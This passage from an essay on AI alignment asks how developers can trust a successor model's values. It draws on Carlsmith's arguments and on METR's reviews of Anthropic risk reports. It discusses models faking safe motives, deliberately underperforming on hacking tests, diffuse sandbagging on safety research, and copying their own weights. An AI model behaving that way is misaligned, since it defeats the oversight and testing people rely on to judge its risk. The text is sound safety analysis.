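Carlsmith presumably knows roughly what Bob wants and that killing a friend would not help him get it. But a developer has to infer a model's aims, and the models midtrained on the Charter showed that a model's stated priorities can be a poor guide to its choices. Reliable knowledge of the successor's aims would be valuable because it can sometimes rule out actions in untested situations, as Bellot and colleagues proved.

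In a talk based on his essay, Carlsmith gives the example of an office worker who could embezzle from an employer. The employer doesn't rely only on the worker's good character, because security, social pressure and laws that could send the worker to prison also make theft less attractive. Similar restraints can apply to AI models, but they weaken as a model gets better at evading them.

Even Bob's record and motives are not independent evidence, because a con artist could fake both. Knowledge of people in general helps, since very few would keep up a false friendship for twenty years to commit a murder. A developer can't as easily dismiss the possibility that a model is faking safe motives, because a competent schemer would try to behave just like a model that has them, and nobody knows how often training produces schemers. Carlsmith notes that very few sciences study subjects that may be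 trying to mislead the researchers.

He also distinguishes two standards for trusting an AI with an option that would be catastrophic if taken. One is to trust the AI as much as we would trust a human with the same option. The other, which he says is the one we actually care about, is to understand the AI well enough to be justifiably comfortable giving it that option. He thinks the human standard may not be very hard to meet for an AI of roughly human ability. Developers can shape an AI's psychology, use tools to look inside it, and test it far more than anyone tests people in even the most sensitive jobs.

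Meeting the human standard might still not be enough. Carlsmith trusts Bob not to kill him, but few people would want to give Bob, or anyone else, an easy way to take over the world. Similarly, showing that the successor is as trustworthy as the predecessor is enough only if the predecessor could be trusted with whatever the successor will be able to do.

### Low risk without evidence of good values

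METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of their alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

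The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone can agree that the risk is low and still doubt the evidence about values. A catastrophe requires a model that would attempt one and is able to succeed. If we pessimistically assume that any hidden difference would lead to an attempt, the probability of an attempt is the 3.8% from the start of this section. If an attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability of a catastrophe is about 0.04%. That might be acceptable for a limited model, even though odds of 25 to 1 against a hidden difference are far from ruling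 out drift.

Suppose the developer has the same evidence about the values of a more capable successor, whose attempt would have a 50% chance of success. The probability of a catastrophe rises to 1.9%. To bring it back to 0.04%, the developer would need odds of about 1,300 to 1 that there is no hidden difference. More results that share the earlier assumption wouldn't be enough, because they can't raise the odds above 50 to 1.

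Evidence that a model has limited capabilities doesn't change how likely it is that its values have drifted. A model that can't break into a power grid is harmless to the grid whether or not its values have changed. When the developer replaces it with one that can, only the evidence about values remains as a reason to think the new model won't harm the grid.

METR's reviews show how much such judgments have depended on capability. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited. METR (May 2026) later considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the company's evidence alone. Other signs that the model wasn't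 capable enough, including METR's own tests, persuaded it.

By November, this argument was becoming harder to make. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low, but concluded that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also raised its own estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The commentary adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning that the models scored too near the top for the tests to measure further progress.

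Evidence about capability can also go out of date quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI systems that improve AI might suddenly produce far more powerful ones.

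A model might also hide what it can do. The first claim in Anthropic's argument about misalignment is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the company lists the chance that this is wrong among the argument's limitations. If a successor deliberately did badly on hacking tests and deliberately behaved well on honesty tests, its deception would make both results falsely reassuring.

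### Making a smaller claim

If the evidence can't show that there is no drift, the developer can make a weaker claim, for example by limiting the situations in which the successor is used. A pharmacy could use it only to answer customers' questions, give it no access to other systems, and pass unusual requests to a pharmacist. These limits keep the inputs similar to those in the tests. If no input is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the rule of three's upper limit on the rate of differing answers rises from 0.03%, for 10,000 matching answers, to 0.3% in use.

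The limit doesn't cover what happens if the restriction fails. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. That failure put Claude in a situation its testers hadn't planned for. New situations can also arise while the restriction holds, such as when a change in the law affects what a pharmacy may sell. A pharmacist can see an unusual request only if a person or program first recognizes that it is unusual.

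The developer could instead claim only that the successor will not do certain harmful things, such as copying its own weights to another computer or sabotaging its operator's work. This is a more modest claim than saying it has kept all of its predecessor's values. Carlsmith expects most such acts to flagrantly violate any reasonable instructions, so a model that reliably followed instructions would avoid them. He adds that a model that accidentally learned to cheat on its tasks during training won't necessarily try to take over the world. The developer's claim could therefore be true even if the successor's values had drifted in some ways.

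For some acts, the developer doesn't need to trust the model. If a bank's software doesn't permit the successor to transfer money, the successor can't do so, whatever its aims, unless it can hack around that restriction.

A list of forbidden acts also misses harms that nobody thought to include and harms made up of allowed acts. Anthropic's report separately discusses "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model holds back a little on many tasks. If a successor did slightly worse safety research than it could, each result might look fine, yet the combined effect could be serious.

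Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It makes a weaker claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which is the kind closest to a hidden difference. For this kind, it argues that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.
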